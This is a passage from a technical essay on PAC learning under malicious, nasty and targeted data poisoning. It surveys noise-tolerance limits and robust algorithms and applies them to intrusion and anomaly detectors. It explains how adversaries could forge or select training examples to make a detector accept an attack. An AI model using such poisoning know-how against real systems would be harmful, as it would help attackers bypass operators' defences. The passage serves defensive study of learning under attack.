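At this rate, the positive examples look the same in all t worlds. The learner must accept at least one uᵢ, because rejecting them all would make its error on positive examples at least ε. If it accepts the forged one, its error on negative examples is 100 percent. For ε = 0.1 and 101 features, the limit is just under 0.1 percent, about a ninetieth of the limit in Theorem 1.

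The proof also requires δ < 1/t. In any world where the learner succeeds with probability 1 − δ, it accepts at least one of the t − 1 acceptable inputs with that probability, so it accepts some particular uₖ with probability at least (1 − δ)/(t − 1). When δ is below 1/t, this is more than δ, so the learner fails too often in world k. Kearns and Li point out that the restriction seems necessary, because a learner that accepted one uᵢ at random and rejected the others would fail only if it picked the forged one, which has probability 1/t.

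With 101 features, the 0.1 percent limit therefore applies only to a user who wants more than 99 percent confidence. At 95 percent confidence, the same argument works with just 19 of the rules and gives a limit of 0.1/18, or about 0.56 percent.

The theorem applies not only to conjunctions but to any class with t rules and t inputs u₁, …, uₜ, where the i-th rule accepts all of these inputs except uᵢ, and one further input that every rule accepts. Kearns and Li note that t can be as large as the VC dimension d, since a set that the class shatters supplies the rules and the inputs uᵢ. If the domain has no extra input that all the rules accept, one of the d shattered inputs must be used for it, so t is d − 1.

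Random mislabelling is enough to cause this failure. In world j, the only negative input is uⱼ, so a forged example is a negative example with the wrong label, which random classification noise would also produce. The contrast with two-sided learning is much larger under random noise, because a learner with both positive and negative examples can tolerate random flips at rates close to one half.

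Kearns and Li also show the effect on *symmetric functions*, rules over n yes-or-no features that depend only on how many features are present. Their positive-only algorithm counts how often each total occurs and accepts the totals that occur often enough. It tolerates malicious noise up to ε/(8n), since an adversary with a larger share could push a false total over the threshold. Their two-sided algorithm accepts a total if it occurs at least as often among the positive examples as among the negative ones. Forged examples of a total now have to outnumber the honest examples against it, so the tolerable rate rises to ε/8. For 100 features and ε = 0.1, the rate rises from 0.0125 percent to 1.25 percent.

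Applying Theorem 2 to anomaly detectors is an inference, because Kearns and Li did not study them. An anomaly detector that trains only on traffic presumed harmless is in a similar position to the positive-only learner. Suppose a server receives 100 rare kinds of harmless request, each about 0.1 percent of its traffic, and an attacker sends one harmful kind equally often. The detector cannot tell which of the 101 rare kinds is the attack. It can reject them all and have a false positive rate α of 10 percent, or accept some and risk accepting the attack.

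In the proof, ε matters only for the harmless requests, because a learner that accepts the attack fails completely on the malicious ones. So ε can be read as the false positive rate that the operator wants to stay below. If that rate is one in a thousand, roughly what Kloft and Laskov set for their detector, the limit with 101 rare kinds falls to one forged request in 100,000.

The ball-shaped rules that centroid detectors use are flexible enough for the construction. In a space with t coordinates, let uᵢ be the point with a 1 in coordinate i and zeros elsewhere, and let v be the origin. Rule j is the ball of radius 1 centred at the average of all the uᵢ except uⱼ. The squared distance from the centre is 1 − 1/(t − 1) to each of the other uᵢ and 1 + 1/(t − 1) to uⱼ, so of these points the ball leaves out only uⱼ. Kloft and Laskov's detector used nearly 17 million coordinates, so dimension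 alone puts almost no restriction on t.

A centroid detector may still work in practice at such tiny noise rates. Theorem 2 shows that every learner has trouble with some pattern of traffic, but real traffic may not contain a hundred equally rare, unrelated kinds of request. The detector also centres its ball on the mean instead of searching for the best ball, and a small share of forged points may barely move the mean. But a detector that retrains on the traffic it accepts can let the attacker build on earlier progress, whereas the PAC learner faces a fixed noise process. An operator can also add known attacks as negative examples, as in two-sided learning, but they may provide little evidence about a new attack unlike them.

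### How much data a learner needs near the limit

Just below ε/(1 + ε), the two worlds of Theorem 1 produce slightly different data. If η is lower than the limit by Δ, the honest rare point occurs more often than the forged one by

$$(1-\eta)\varepsilon - \eta = (1+\varepsilon)\Delta.$$

With ε = 0.1 and Δ = 0.01, the noise rate is 8.09 percent. Among 1,000 positive examples, the learner can expect about 92 at the honest point and 81 at the forged one. This difference of 11 is smaller than its typical random fluctuation of about 13, so 1,000 examples are not enough to distinguish the worlds reliably. In general, for m examples, the difference grows in proportion to mΔ and the fluctuation in proportion to √(mε), so the learner needs at least on the order of ε/Δ² examples.

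*Noise-tolerant Learning Near the Information-theoretic Bound* gives a lower bound for every class of VC dimension d. A learner with a deterministic hypothesis needs a number of examples of the order

$$\frac{\varepsilon}{\Delta^2} + \frac{d}{\Delta}.$$

Informally, the second term arises because the adversary can already force an error close to ε, which leaves the learner only about Δ for mistakes that come from having a finite sample. Learning a class of VC dimension d to accuracy Δ takes on the order of d/Δ examples even with uncorrupted data.

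The lower bound cannot be much better in general, because an algorithm in the same paper learns the class of all subsets of d points with about this many examples, up to logarithmic factors. Minimum disagreement does worse. When Δ is small compared with ε, it needs at least on the order of dε/Δ² examples under some distributions. For ε = 0.1 and d = 100, leaving out the constants, the formulas give:

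| Distance below the limit (Δ) | Noise rate (η) | Lower bound for any deterministic hypothesis | Lower bound for minimum disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 8.09% | 11,000 | 100,000 |
| 0.001 | 8.99% | 200,000 | 10 million |
| 0.0001 | 9.08% | 11 million | 1 billion |

A rough calculation shows where the extra factor of d comes from. Suppose the class can label 2d rare points in any way, and each point has probability ε/d. Minimum disagreement gives each point its majority label, so the adversary has to outvote the honest examples at d of the points to cause an error of ε. It has about mΔ too few forged examples to do this. But the number of honest examples varies by about √(mε/d) from point to point, and the adversary can choose points where it happens to be low. Over d points, this reduces the number of forgeries needed by roughly √(mεd), which is enough to make up the shortfall until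 m reaches the order of dε/Δ².

Anyone checking a claimed tolerance should therefore ask how much data it requires. If the noise rate is 9 percent and the limit is 9.09 percent, the guarantee may hold only for a dataset larger than anyone will collect.

### Hypotheses that toss a coin

The proof of Theorem 1 assumes that the hypothesis gives each input a fixed label, but a randomised hypothesis need not do so. In the example with four lengths, a randomised hypothesis could always accept 250 bytes, always reject 500, and accept 150 and 350 half the time. Its error would then be ε/2 on each source in both worlds, which is below ε, even though the two worlds still can't be distinguished.

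Kearns and Li wrote that all their results also hold for randomised hypotheses. This example shows that Theorem 1 does not. *Randomized Hypotheses and Minimum Disagreement Hypothesis for Learning with Noise* established that the limit rises to

$$\eta = \frac{2\varepsilon}{1+2\varepsilon}.$$

Giving the disputed point a probability of 2ε instead of ε shows why the limit rises no further. The worlds now match when η = (1 − η)2ε. A hypothesis that accepts the point with probability q has an error of 2ε(1 − q) in one world and 2εq in the other, so its error is at least ε in one of them. At ε = 0.1, the limit is 16.7 percent. The survey *The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory* (2025) states the malicious-noise limit only in this form, but the lower figure applies when the hypothesis must be deterministic.

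Randomisation also reduces the number of examples needed near the deterministic limit of ε/(1 + ε). A randomised learner can tolerate noise rates slightly above that limit with on the order of d/ε examples, up to logarithmic factors. For ε = 0.1 and d = 100 this is about 1,000 examples, at a noise rate where no amount of data would be enough for a deterministic hypothesis. The number needed rises again near the randomised limit of 2ε/(1 + 2ε), where every class of VC dimension d needs on the order of dε/Δ² examples, and Δ is now the distance of the noise rate below this higher limit.

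For a long time nobody knew how to reach the lowest randomised error, half of η/(1 − η), with a reasonable amount of data. Blanc reports that Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues came close in 1999, but only with a sample larger than the whole domain. With a sample proportional to d, they could only reduce the error to 6/7 of η/(1 − η). At 5 percent malicious noise, this is an error of 4.5 percent, compared with 5.3 percent for a deterministic hypothesis and 2.6 percent for the optimum. Blanc's 2026 algorithm gets within any chosen distance s of the optimum using on the order of d/s² examples.

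Blanc's algorithm keeps a weighted collection of rules from the class. It repeatedly looks for the rule that, if true, would make its current hypothesis look worst, and gives that rule more weight. To label an input, it takes a weighted vote and converts the result into a probability that favours the majority more strongly than the vote itself does. For example, if three quarters of the weight is on "positive", the hypothesis outputs "positive" with probability at least 5/6.

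Drawing one rule from the collection would not be good enough. In one example, each rule in the class accepts exactly one of ten points, and the adversary controls a tenth of the data. There are ten possible worlds, each with a different true rule. The honest source never produces the point that the true rule accepts, and the adversary supplies that point with a negative label. In every world, the learner sees all ten points equally often, always labeled negative. Any random mixture of rules from the class has an error of at least 10 percent in some world. A hypothesis that rejects every point has no error in any world, but it is not in the class.

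Under nasty noise, a randomised learner that knows the distribution can reduce its error from 3η/2 to η. A large enough sample of clean, unlabelled inputs can take the place of a complete description of the distribution. The learner can compare this sample with the training data and notice kinds of input that have become too common. Blanc also proved that the lowest error is η under nasty classification noise, even for an unknown distribution.

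These errors correspond to the following limits for a user who wants an error below 10 percent, whatever the distribution of the inputs:

| Noise model | Deterministic hypothesis | Randomised hypothesis |
|---|---|---|
| Random classification noise | 50% | 50% |
| Malicious noise | ε/(1 + ε) = 9.1% | 2ε/(1 + 2ε) = 16.7% |
| Nasty classification noise | ε/2 = 5% | ε = 10% |
| Nasty noise, learner does not know the distribution | ε/2 = 5% | 2ε/3 = 6.7% |
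| Nasty noise, learner knows the distribution | ε/2 = 5% | ε = 10% |

The improvement is in the average error, so it may help little against an attacker who wants to get one exploit past a filter. If the filter accepts the exploit with probability one half, independently on each attempt, the attacker needs two attempts on average.

### Whether the proof needs a contrived distribution

The distributions in these proofs look artificial. Real traffic has more than four request lengths, and a disputed length is unlikely to have a probability of exactly ε. One bad distribution is still enough to refute a PAC guarantee, because the guarantee covers every distribution. But this is not much use to an operator who cares only about the distribution of their own traffic.

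Blanc found that the limits η/(1 − η) and 2η for deterministic hypotheses depend on the construction's *heavy point*, a single input that carries a substantial share of the probability. If there are no heavy points, one can convert a randomised hypothesis into a deterministic one by tossing a coin for each possible input in advance and keeping the results. Some inputs get the wrong label, but with many inputs of small probability the total error stays close to its average. If no input has probability above p, the conversion adds error of order √(p ln(1/δ)). For p = one in a million and δ = 0.05, this is about 0.0017, ignoring a constant factor.

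Without heavy points, the malicious-noise limit for a deterministic hypothesis thus rises from about 9.1 to nearly 16.7 percent at ε = 0.1. It does not rise further in general, because the argument for the higher limit works without heavy points. Suppose two rules disagree on a region that has probability 2ε under the honest distribution and contains any number of inputs. The adversary draws inputs from this region in their natural proportions and gives them the false rule's labels. At η = 2ε/(1 + 2ε), the labels in the region are evenly split whichever rule is true. Any hypothesis agrees with one rule on part of the region and with the other on the rest, so its errors under the two rules add up to at least 2ε, and one of them is at least ε.

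The honest distribution is the same in both worlds, so knowing it exactly does not help the learner. The argument requires only that the class contain two rules that disagree on a fraction 2ε of the traffic. Intervals meet this requirement under almost any smooth distribution of request lengths, because we can raise one rule's upper limit until the extra slice contains 20 percent of the requests.

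Heavy points also occur in practice. For example, a monitoring service may send a server the same request every minute. Blanc suggests that a practical learner could memorise the labels of such points. That works if the labels come from a trustworthy source, but an adversary may have supplied some of the labels in a poisoned training set. An operator would therefore have to check the most common inputs by hand, which is feasible if there are only a few.

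A learner can do better than these limits when every two rules in its class disagree on a large share of the actual traffic. If that share is at least 30 percent, a false rule contradicts at least 30 percent of the honest examples. With enough data, minimum disagreement then finds the true rule exactly at any malicious noise rate below 0.3/1.3, or about 23 percent. This doesn't apply to intervals, because moving an endpoint slightly can produce a new interval that disagrees with the original on very little of the traffic.

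## Finding an algorithm that tolerates noise in reasonable time

Minimum disagreement attains the limits for deterministic hypotheses if the search can be completed. For many classes, nobody knows a fast way to search, so a usable algorithm may tolerate far less noise than is possible in principle. Researchers have raised the noise rate that fast algorithms can tolerate for some classes by exploiting their structure, and for others by making assumptions about the honest data. An operator who relies on such an assumption needs to know whether their traffic satisfies it.

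### Searching for a rule that fits the data

A learner can settle for a rule that fits the examples well enough. Suppose the class contains finitely many rules and the learner draws equal numbers of positive and negative examples. Theorem 7 of Kearns and Li shows that if the noise rate η is below ε/4, any rule that contradicts at most a fraction ε/2 of each kind of example has, with high probability, an error below ε on each source. At ε = 0.1, this guarantee requires a noise rate below 2.5 percent, compared with the absolute limit of 9.09 percent.

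A rule with an error of at least ε on positive examples contradicts, on average, at least a fraction (1 − η)ε of the positive sample, which is more than 3ε/4. It can pass the test only if luck brings this down to ε/2, and the probability of that is at most e^(−εm/24). The true rule contradicts only forgeries, which make up less than ε/4 of the sample on average, so it will almost certainly pass. Adding up the chance of a lucky pass over all |H| rules and setting the total to δ/2 gives

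$$m = \frac{24}{\varepsilon}\left(\ln|H| + \ln\frac{2}{\delta}\right).$$

A conjunction over 20 yes-or-no features can require each feature to be present, require it to be absent, or ignore it, so there are 3²⁰ conjunctions, or about 3.5 billion. For ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the formula requires about 6,160 examples of each kind.

Testing every conjunction against all these examples takes about 4 × 10¹³ comparisons, which a modern computer can manage. With 100 features, the sample grows only to about 27,300 of each kind, because its size depends on the logarithm of the number of conjunctions. But a brute-force search has to test every conjunction, and there are now 5 × 10⁴⁷ of them, too many for any computer.

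An efficient search may not exist. Klivans, Tikhonov and colleagues (2026) note in *Efficient Robust Learning at the Information-Theoretic Limit* that minimum disagreement is NP-hard in the worst case, even for linear classifiers, which compare a weighted sum of the features with a threshold. A fast method for an NP-hard problem would also give fast methods for thousands of other problems that have no known fast method.

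An approximate search still gives some protection. Kearns and Li proved that any fast algorithm that always finds a rule with at most r times the minimum number of contradictions yields a fast learner that tolerates malicious noise at a rate of ε/(8r). Conversely, a fast learner that tolerates a rate of ε/r and outputs a rule from the class can be used to find a rule with at most 2r times the minimum. Noise-tolerant learning within a class is therefore about as hard as approximately minimizing contradictions.

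### Running a fragile learner many times

Kearns and Li also found a way to reuse an algorithm designed for honest data. Suppose the algorithm needs s examples to reach an error of ε/8 with 50 percent confidence. The learner runs it many times, each time on s fresh examples. Most runs will include forgeries and may produce any rule, but a few will receive only honest data, and about half of those will produce a good rule. The learner cannot tell which runs were clean, so it tests all the resulting rules on another sample and keeps the one that contradicts the fewest examples. This sample also contains forgeries, but at noise rates up to ε/8 there are too few to make a bad rule look better than a good one.

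The method tolerates a noise rate of order (ln s)/s, subject to that limit of ε/8. For s = 1,000 this is about 0.7 percent, so an average run contains about seven forgeries. The proof uses 2s² ln(3/δ) runs, which at δ = 0.05 is about 8.2 million runs and 8.2 billion examples. Kearns and Li note that their bound of 1/s² on the chance of a clean run is loose. The actual chance at this noise rate is close to 1/s, so about 8,400 runs are enough.

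One forgery among 75 examples was enough to ruin the interval learner, which takes the shortest interval around the positive examples. The learner needs 222 honest examples to reach an error of 0.0125 with 50 percent confidence. At a noise rate of 1.25 percent, about 6 percent of samples of that size contain no forgery, so about 130 runs give a 98 percent chance that at least one run produces a good rule. The final comparison takes roughly another 2,200 examples of each kind. This repair takes little computation and assumes nothing about honest traffic.

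The repair works less well for flexible classes. If the noise rate is well below 1/s, a single run will probably contain no forgery, so repeated runs improve the tolerance by only a factor of about ln s. A learner also needs at least on the order of d/ε examples, so the conversion can tolerate at most about (ε/d) ln(d/ε). Ignoring constant factors, this limit is again 0.7 percent for ε = 0.1 and d = 100, and about 0.01 percent for d = 10,000.

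### Where counting is enough

For symmetric functions, which depend only on how many features are present, finding the function that disagrees with the fewest examples takes a single pass through the data. Kearns and Li's two-sided algorithm compares the number of positive and negative examples that have each total, so 20 features need 42 counts, two for each total from 0 to 20.

Suppose 40 positive and 12 negative examples have exactly seven features present. All inputs with seven features have the same true label, so either the 40 or the 12 must be forgeries. The hypothesis accepts this total, so it contradicts only the smaller group. Over all the totals, it therefore contradicts no more examples than the adversary forged, and Theorem 7 guarantees a low error at noise rates up to ε/8. The algorithm needs about as many examples as a learner with honest data would. The same method works for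 any class whose rules give all inputs in a known group the same label, if there are few groups. An operator could use it to learn rules that allow or block requests based on which of 50 pages they are for. The operator chooses the groups, so they don't need to check any property of the traffic.

Conjunctions are harder because their requirements overlap. Requiring feature j makes a conjunction reject every harmful request that lacks j. Each feature thus corresponds to a set of harmful requests, and a conjunction rejects all harmful requests if the sets for its required features together cover them. Requiring a feature also makes the conjunction contradict the positive examples that lack it. Kearns and Li constructed data in which each positive example lacks at most one feature, so the total number of contradicted examples is the sum of the numbers for each required feature. The best conjunction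 then corresponds to the collection of sets that covers every harmful request while contradicting the fewest positive examples.

Finding the cover with the lowest total weight is the *set cover* problem, which is NP-hard. The usual greedy method repeatedly picks the set with the lowest weight per newly covered element, and for m elements its cover can weigh about ln m times the optimum. Kearns and Li proved that a fast learner for conjunctions that tolerates a noise rate of ε/r would give a fast set cover algorithm whose covers weigh at most 2r times the optimum. A learner that tolerated a fixed fraction of ε, regardless of the number of features, would therefore beat the greedy method, and they considered that such a result would be a significant breakthrough. Their reduction covers only learners that output a conjunction, so a learner that outputs another kind of rule might do better.

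They also used the connection in the other direction, to learn conjunctions with at most k requirements. Their algorithm adds requirements greedily until the conjunction rejects nearly all the negative examples, and it uses the positive examples to estimate how often each requirement would reject a positive. It tolerates a noise rate of order ε/(k log(k log(d)/ε)), where d is the number of features. The factor k appears because a forged positive example can count against every requirement in the true rule. The number of irrelevant features hardly affects the tolerated rate, so the algorithm suits a rule that uses, for example, three features out of thousands.

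Another approach restricts how the learner uses its data. *Noise Tolerant Algorithms for Learning and Searching* (Aslam, 1995) describes Kearns's *statistical query* model, in which an algorithm can request only averages over the examples, such as the share that are positive and have feature 3. Malicious noise at rate η changes the expected value of any such share by at most η. If the algorithm still works when every answer is off by a little over 1 percentage point, it can tolerate about 1 percent malicious noise, however many queries it makes. Estimating a share that closely takes on the order of 10,000 examples. For a learner that needs 10,000 examples, the repeated-run method would tolerate only about 0.09 percent.

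Decatur proved that statistical-query algorithms tolerate malicious errors, and Aslam reports that they do better than the repeated-run method in some interesting cases. Nearly all known PAC algorithms have a version that uses only averages. A notable exception is the algorithm for parity rules, which depend on whether the number of features present from some hidden subset is odd or even. A developer can tell whether an algorithm uses only averages by reading it, without examining the traffic.

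### Boosting that does not chase forgeries

Boosting builds an accurate rule out of many rules that are each slightly better than guessing. After every round, it gives more weight to the examples that the rules so far get wrong, then looks for a new rule that does well on the reweighted data. Good rules keep getting mislabelled forgeries wrong, so ordinary boosting gives those forgeries more and more weight.

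Servedio's *smooth boosting* (2003) prevents this by limiting the weight of each example. If no example in a sample of m may have more than 1/(εm) of the total weight, the ηm forgeries together have at most η/ε of it. If each rule beats guessing by about γ on honest data, the forgeries cannot cancel that advantage while η/ε is well below γ, so the method tolerates noise of order εγ. Blanc and colleagues showed that smooth boosting also works under nasty noise.

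For linear classifiers, or *halfspaces*, γ is the *margin*, the smallest distance between an honest point and the true boundary when the points have length at most about 1. *Efficient PAC Learning of Halfspaces with Constant Malicious Noise Rate* (Shen, 2024) reviews the results under this assumption. Long and Servedio improved the tolerable rate in 2011, but only by a factor of √(log(1/γ)). They also proved that no algorithm that minimises a convex surrogate loss can tolerate a noise rate above order εγ. A convex surrogate loss is a penalty used in place of the number of mistakes because it is easier to minimise. Support vector machines and logistic regression both use one. Ignoring constants, this limit is 0.5 percent when ε = 0.1 and γ = 0.05.

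An operator with a trusted, labelled sample can calculate the widest margin that any linear rule achieves on it. This shows whether the margin assumption is plausible, but the assumption also covers future honest data, and a single ordinary request near the boundary would violate it. I would not expect a wide margin in intrusion detection, because attackers disguise harmful requests as harmless ones, which puts genuine examples close to the boundary.

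### Halfspaces when the honest data have a known shape

With no assumptions about the data, the best known efficient algorithms for halfspaces tolerate a noise rate of about ε/d, where d is now both the number of features and the VC dimension. At ε = 0.1 and d = 100, this is about 0.1 percent, roughly a ninetieth of the absolute limit. According to *Sample-Optimal PAC Learning of Halfspaces with Malicious Noise* (2021), whether efficient algorithms could reach the optimal rate remained unsettled for decades.

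Most of the progress came from assuming a distribution. Klivans, Long and Servedio (2009) studied points spread uniformly over a sphere and then the broader family of *isotropic log-concave* distributions. A log-concave distribution has a single hump and tails that fall off at least exponentially, as the Gaussian does, and "isotropic" means that it is centred at zero with the same variance in every direction. Awasthi, Balcan and Long (2017) raised the tolerable rate for this family to order ε, which matches the absolute limit up to a constant factor. Diakonikolas, Kane and Stewart (2018) achieved the same order against nasty noise for Gaussian data. In 2020 Talwar combined a margin with a distributional assumption. Shen compares the rates, which omit constant factors here:

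| Algorithm | Assumption about honest data | Tolerable noise rate |
|---|---|---|
| Kearns and Li | None | ε/d |
| Servedio | Margin γ | εγ |
| Klivans, Long and Servedio | Uniform on a sphere | ε²/log(d/ε), ignoring further log factors |
| Klivans, Long and Servedio | Isotropic log-concave | ε³/log²(d/ε) |
| Awasthi, Balcan and Long | Isotropic log-concave | ε |
| Diakonikolas, Kane and Stewart | Standard Gaussian (nasty noise) | ε |
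| Talwar | Margin γ and a mixture of log-concave clusters | γ |
| Shen | Margin γ and a mixture of log-concave clusters | A constant |

Assuming that the data is log-concave does not always improve noise tolerance. If the constants are equal, then at ε = 0.1 the 2009 rate for log-concave data is higher than ε/d only when there are more than about 14,000 features.

A trusted sample can refute log-concavity but cannot prove it. If data is log-concave, the distribution of any weighted sum of its features has a single hump, so one such sum whose histogram clearly has two humps is enough to rule the assumption out. Web traffic would probably fail this test, because logins, image downloads and searches form separate clusters. Counts of byte sequences, like those in the Fraunhofer detector, are also zero for most requests and occasionally large, so their distribution is far from Gaussian.

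Shen assumes that the honest data are an equal mixture of at most 64 log-concave clusters, and that every honest point lies at least a distance γ from the boundary, where γ is at least 16 ln(2/ε)/√d. The algorithm first discards points that lie implausibly far out. It then weights each remaining example between 0 and 1, keeping the total weight high while ensuring that the weighted variance in every direction is no larger than honest data would produce. Finally, it fits a halfspace by minimising the weighted hinge loss, the penalty that support vector machines use.

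The weights work because forgeries do the most damage when they all pull the boundary the same way, which raises the variance in that direction. Without weights, their combined pull can be proportional to their number, which is why Talwar's analysis reached only order γ. Shen's weights reduce the forgeries' pull by a factor of about √d. A misclassified point has many honest points at a similar distance from the boundary, and their combined pull is proportional to γ, which is also of order 1/√d. Both pulls shrink at the same rate as d grows, so the tolerable noise rate need not shrink.

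This rate can exceed ε/(1 + ε) because the assumptions exclude the distributions in Kearns and Li's proof, where two rules disagree only on a rare point. But the rate that Shen proves tolerable is 2⁻³², or about one forgery in 4.3 billion examples, so it exceeds ε/(1 + ε) only when the target error ε is below about 2.3 × 10⁻¹⁰. With 1,000 features, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the theorem requires about 5 trillion examples. Shen made little effort to optimise the constants, and left open whether an efficient algorithm could tolerate rates close to one half.

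The clusters are easier to check than the margin. In an equal mixture of at most 64 clusters, each makes up at least 1/64 of the data, or about 1.6 percent. If a distinct kind of honest request makes up only 0.5 percent of an operator's trusted sample, the theorem probably does not apply.

### Filtering against a clean sample

*The Power of Iterative Filtering for Supervised Learning with (Heavy) Contamination* (Klivans, Stavropoulos and colleagues, 2025) extended efficient learning to many classes beyond single halfspaces. Its method works for rules that a low-degree polynomial approximates well on honest data. When an attacker can change only labels, a learner can fit the low-degree polynomial with the smallest total absolute error and predict from its value. An attacker who can also forge inputs can ruin this fit with a single point, because a polynomial can take enormous values far from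 the honest data.

Their algorithm compares the training data with a *reference sample*, a set of unlabelled inputs drawn from the honest distribution. It looks for a polynomial whose values are small on average over the reference sample but have too large a sum over the training data. It then picks a threshold that the polynomial exceeds at least R times as often on the training data as on the reference sample, and removes the training points whose values exceed it. For example, if R is 10 and a polynomial exceeds some threshold on 3 percent of the training data but only 0.1 percent of the reference sample, the algorithm can remove that 3 percent, and only about a thirtieth of the removed points will be honest. It repeats this until no such polynomial remains, then fits a polynomial to the remaining data. Some forgeries survive, but they have too little influence to spoil the fit.

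Under nasty noise, the resulting error is at most 2η + ε, which is optimal for deterministic hypotheses. For rules that combine several halfspaces, the earlier bound by Diakonikolas, Kane and Stewart included a term that grows as η^(1/11), which is 53 percent at a noise rate of 0.1 percent.

The honest distribution must be *hypercontractive*, which means roughly that no low-degree polynomial can be tiny almost everywhere and huge on rare inputs. A parameter A measures how close a distribution comes to violating this condition, and the running time grows with A. Gaussian and log-concave distributions satisfy the condition with moderate A, but rare features make A large. If a yes-or-no feature is present in a fraction p of honest requests, A must be at least 1/(2√p), which is 500 for a feature that occurs once in a million requests. An operator can calculate this lower bound from a trusted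 sample, and a detector with millions of byte-sequence features will have many rare ones.

Klivans and colleagues also considered *heavy contamination*, where an attacker may add any number of examples but cannot remove any. If the best rule in the class contradicts k of all the examples and there are m honest ones, their learner's error is at most k/m + ε. Suppose the true rule is in the class and an attacker adds 9,000 examples to 1,000 honest ones. If only 50 of the added examples have false labels, the bound is 5 percent plus ε. If 500 have false labels, it is 50 percent plus ε, which is no better than guessing. When every added example has a false label, k/m is η/(1 − η), the familiar limit for malicious noise.

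This bound suits cases where an outsider can add many strange inputs to a system but has little control over their labels. To use it, the operator must know that outsiders cannot delete data, which the system's design can often confirm, and must estimate the minimum number of honest examples. The bound also requires a stronger condition on the class, which must have low-degree polynomials that stay just above and just below each rule. For *monotone* rules, where adding a feature can never change the answer from yes to no, the number of examples needed under heavy contamination grows exponentially with the number of features.

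Randomised hypotheses can reduce the error further. Blanc's algorithm for malicious noise needs on the order of 1/ε minimum-disagreement searches, but each search may be infeasible. His algorithm for nasty noise under a known distribution had no efficient version, even if those searches took no time. The 2026 paper by Klivans and colleagues gives one, with an error of η + ε. In each round, the algorithm forms a weighted majority of rules from the class. It then shifts weight towards rules that, if true, would make this majority look inaccurate and would mean that little of the data was corrupted. The final hypothesis picks one of these majorities at random.

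For classes with good polynomial approximations, a related algorithm achieves the same error without a minimum-disagreement search. For a single halfspace on Gaussian data with d features, it takes about d^(1/ε²) steps, ignoring constants and logarithms in the exponent. This is polynomial in d for a fixed ε, but with ε = 0.1 and 20 features it comes to 20¹⁰⁰, or about 10¹³⁰, steps. The 2025 filtering algorithm has an exponent of order 1/ε⁸ for combinations of halfspaces. These results establish which problems have polynomial-time solutions, but nobody could run the algorithms at such settings.

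*Testable learning* checks distributional assumptions automatically. A testable learner either outputs a rule with a certified error or reports that the data do not fit the assumption. The 2025 paper gives the first such algorithms for functions of halfspaces under any fixed log-concave distribution, including versions that must accept data that are only close to it. In a poisoned system, the learner could reject the data either because honest traffic does not fit the assumption or because an attacker has distorted it. An attacker could also provoke rejections to stop the system from retraining.

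The reference sample may be the hardest requirement to meet. An operator might record traffic on a closed network or from trusted staff, but such traffic may differ from the public's, and a recording goes out of date as honest traffic changes. An operator building an anomaly detector has little need for the algorithm once this requirement is met, because anyone with a large, recent and trustworthy sample of harmless traffic can train the detector on it directly. The algorithm is more useful for training a classifier, since the reference sample needs no labels and can help to clean a labelled set from less trustworthy sources.

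## Bounding the damage to one chosen input or one dataset

A detector that misclassifies only 0.1 percent of requests still fails if the attacker's exploit is among them, and poisoning lets the attacker influence which requests are misclassified. In *instance-targeted poisoning*, the attacker corrupts the training data to cause a mistake on one input chosen in advance.

Chornomaz, Koren and colleagues (2025) describe the standard model in *Agnostic Learning under Targeted Poisoning*. A source draws m training examples and one target example from the same distribution. The adversary sees all of them and replaces up to a fraction η of the training examples. The learner trains without knowing the target, and it fails if its hypothesis mislabels the target. This adversary can do everything a nasty adversary can, and it also knows the test input.

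Suppose a training set holds 10,000 requests, 100 of each of 100 kinds, and any combination of kinds may be harmful, so the class of rules has VC dimension 100. An attacker who can change 50 examples (η = 0.5 percent) can reverse half the labels of one kind, and then no learner can do better than guess whether that kind is harmful. The average error can still stay within the nasty-noise limit of 2η, or 1 percent, because the attacker has left the other 99 kinds alone. But the attacker can choose any kind, so a targeted attack on any given request can succeed about half the time.

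### Attacks that use only correct labels

Checking every label would not catch the adversary studied in *Learning under p-Tampering Attacks* (Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody, 2018). It acts like a malicious adversary at rate η, except that each replacement must be an input the honest source could produce, with its correct label. The adversary can therefore only make the sample unrepresentative.

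Let δ be the probability that the learner gets the target wrong after training on honest data. Whenever the adversary gets a turn, it estimates how likely the mistake is given the examples so far, and chooses a replacement that makes it more likely. For a mistake that either happens or does not, their formula works out to a new probability of

$$\frac{\delta}{1-\eta(1-\delta)}.$$

At η = 0.1, this raises a 10 percent chance of a mistake to about 11 percent. An adversary who can only discard an example and let the source draw another raises it to 10.9 percent.

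The same adversary cannot prevent PAC learning when some rule in the class fits the honest data perfectly. Honest examples still arrive at rate 1 − η and eventually contradict every high-error rule, while the correctly labelled replacements never contradict the true rule. A guarantee about average error can therefore hold under an attack that makes a mistake on a chosen input more likely. Mahloujifar and colleagues also found that PAC learning can become impossible, even with correct labels, if the adversary sees the honest examples before choosing which ones to replace.

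### Why about √m changes can be enough

An adversary who sees the whole training set can do far more damage. In *The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning*, Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody (2019) proved that such an adversary can make an occasional mistake nearly certain by replacing on the order of √m of the m training examples, again using only correct labels. For a million examples, √m is 1,000, or 0.1 percent of the data.

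The theorem has these conditions:

- The learner is deterministic, and its m honest examples are independent draws with correct labels.
- The adversary knows the learner and the true rule, and sees all m examples before replacing any.
- On honest data, the mistake happens with some probability δ greater than zero.

For any γ between 0 and 1, some attack then makes the mistake happen with probability at least 1 − γ while replacing at most

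$$\sqrt{m\,\ln\frac{1}{\delta\gamma}}$$

examples. With m = 1,000,000 and δ = γ = 0.01, the budget is about 3,000, or 0.3 percent. If the limit applies only to the average number of replacements, about 1,500 are enough to cause the mistake every time. The "mistake" can be any property of the hypothesis, such as a wrong label on one input or an average error above some threshold.

Random samples already vary by this much. Suppose half of all honest requests are encrypted, and a learner gets the target wrong whenever more than 501,160 of its million training requests are encrypted. The number of encrypted requests has a standard deviation of 500, so honest data cross that threshold about 1 percent of the time. In an average sample, the adversary can cross it by replacing about 1,160 unencrypted requests with encrypted ones. About 2,300 replacements are enough for all but the 1 percent of samples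 with the fewest encrypted requests.

The general proof applies an inequality due to Talagrand to the set of all samples that cause the mistake, which has probability δ. The inequality implies that a random sample is more than b replacements away from this set with probability at most e^(−b²/m)/δ. Setting this bound equal to γ and solving for b gives the budget. The attack never needs a false label because the honest source could have produced every sample in the set.

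The budget depends on δ, the probability that honest data cause the mistake, and a learner can make δ extremely small for some inputs. If δ is e^(−1000), the formula gives nearly 32,000 replacements. If δ is zero, the theorem gives no attack. The proof shows that suitable replacements exist but does not give a fast way to find them. The attack also replaces stored examples, so the outsider in Kloft and Laskov's model, who can only append data, could not carry it out.

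### How much of the traffic a targeted attack can reach

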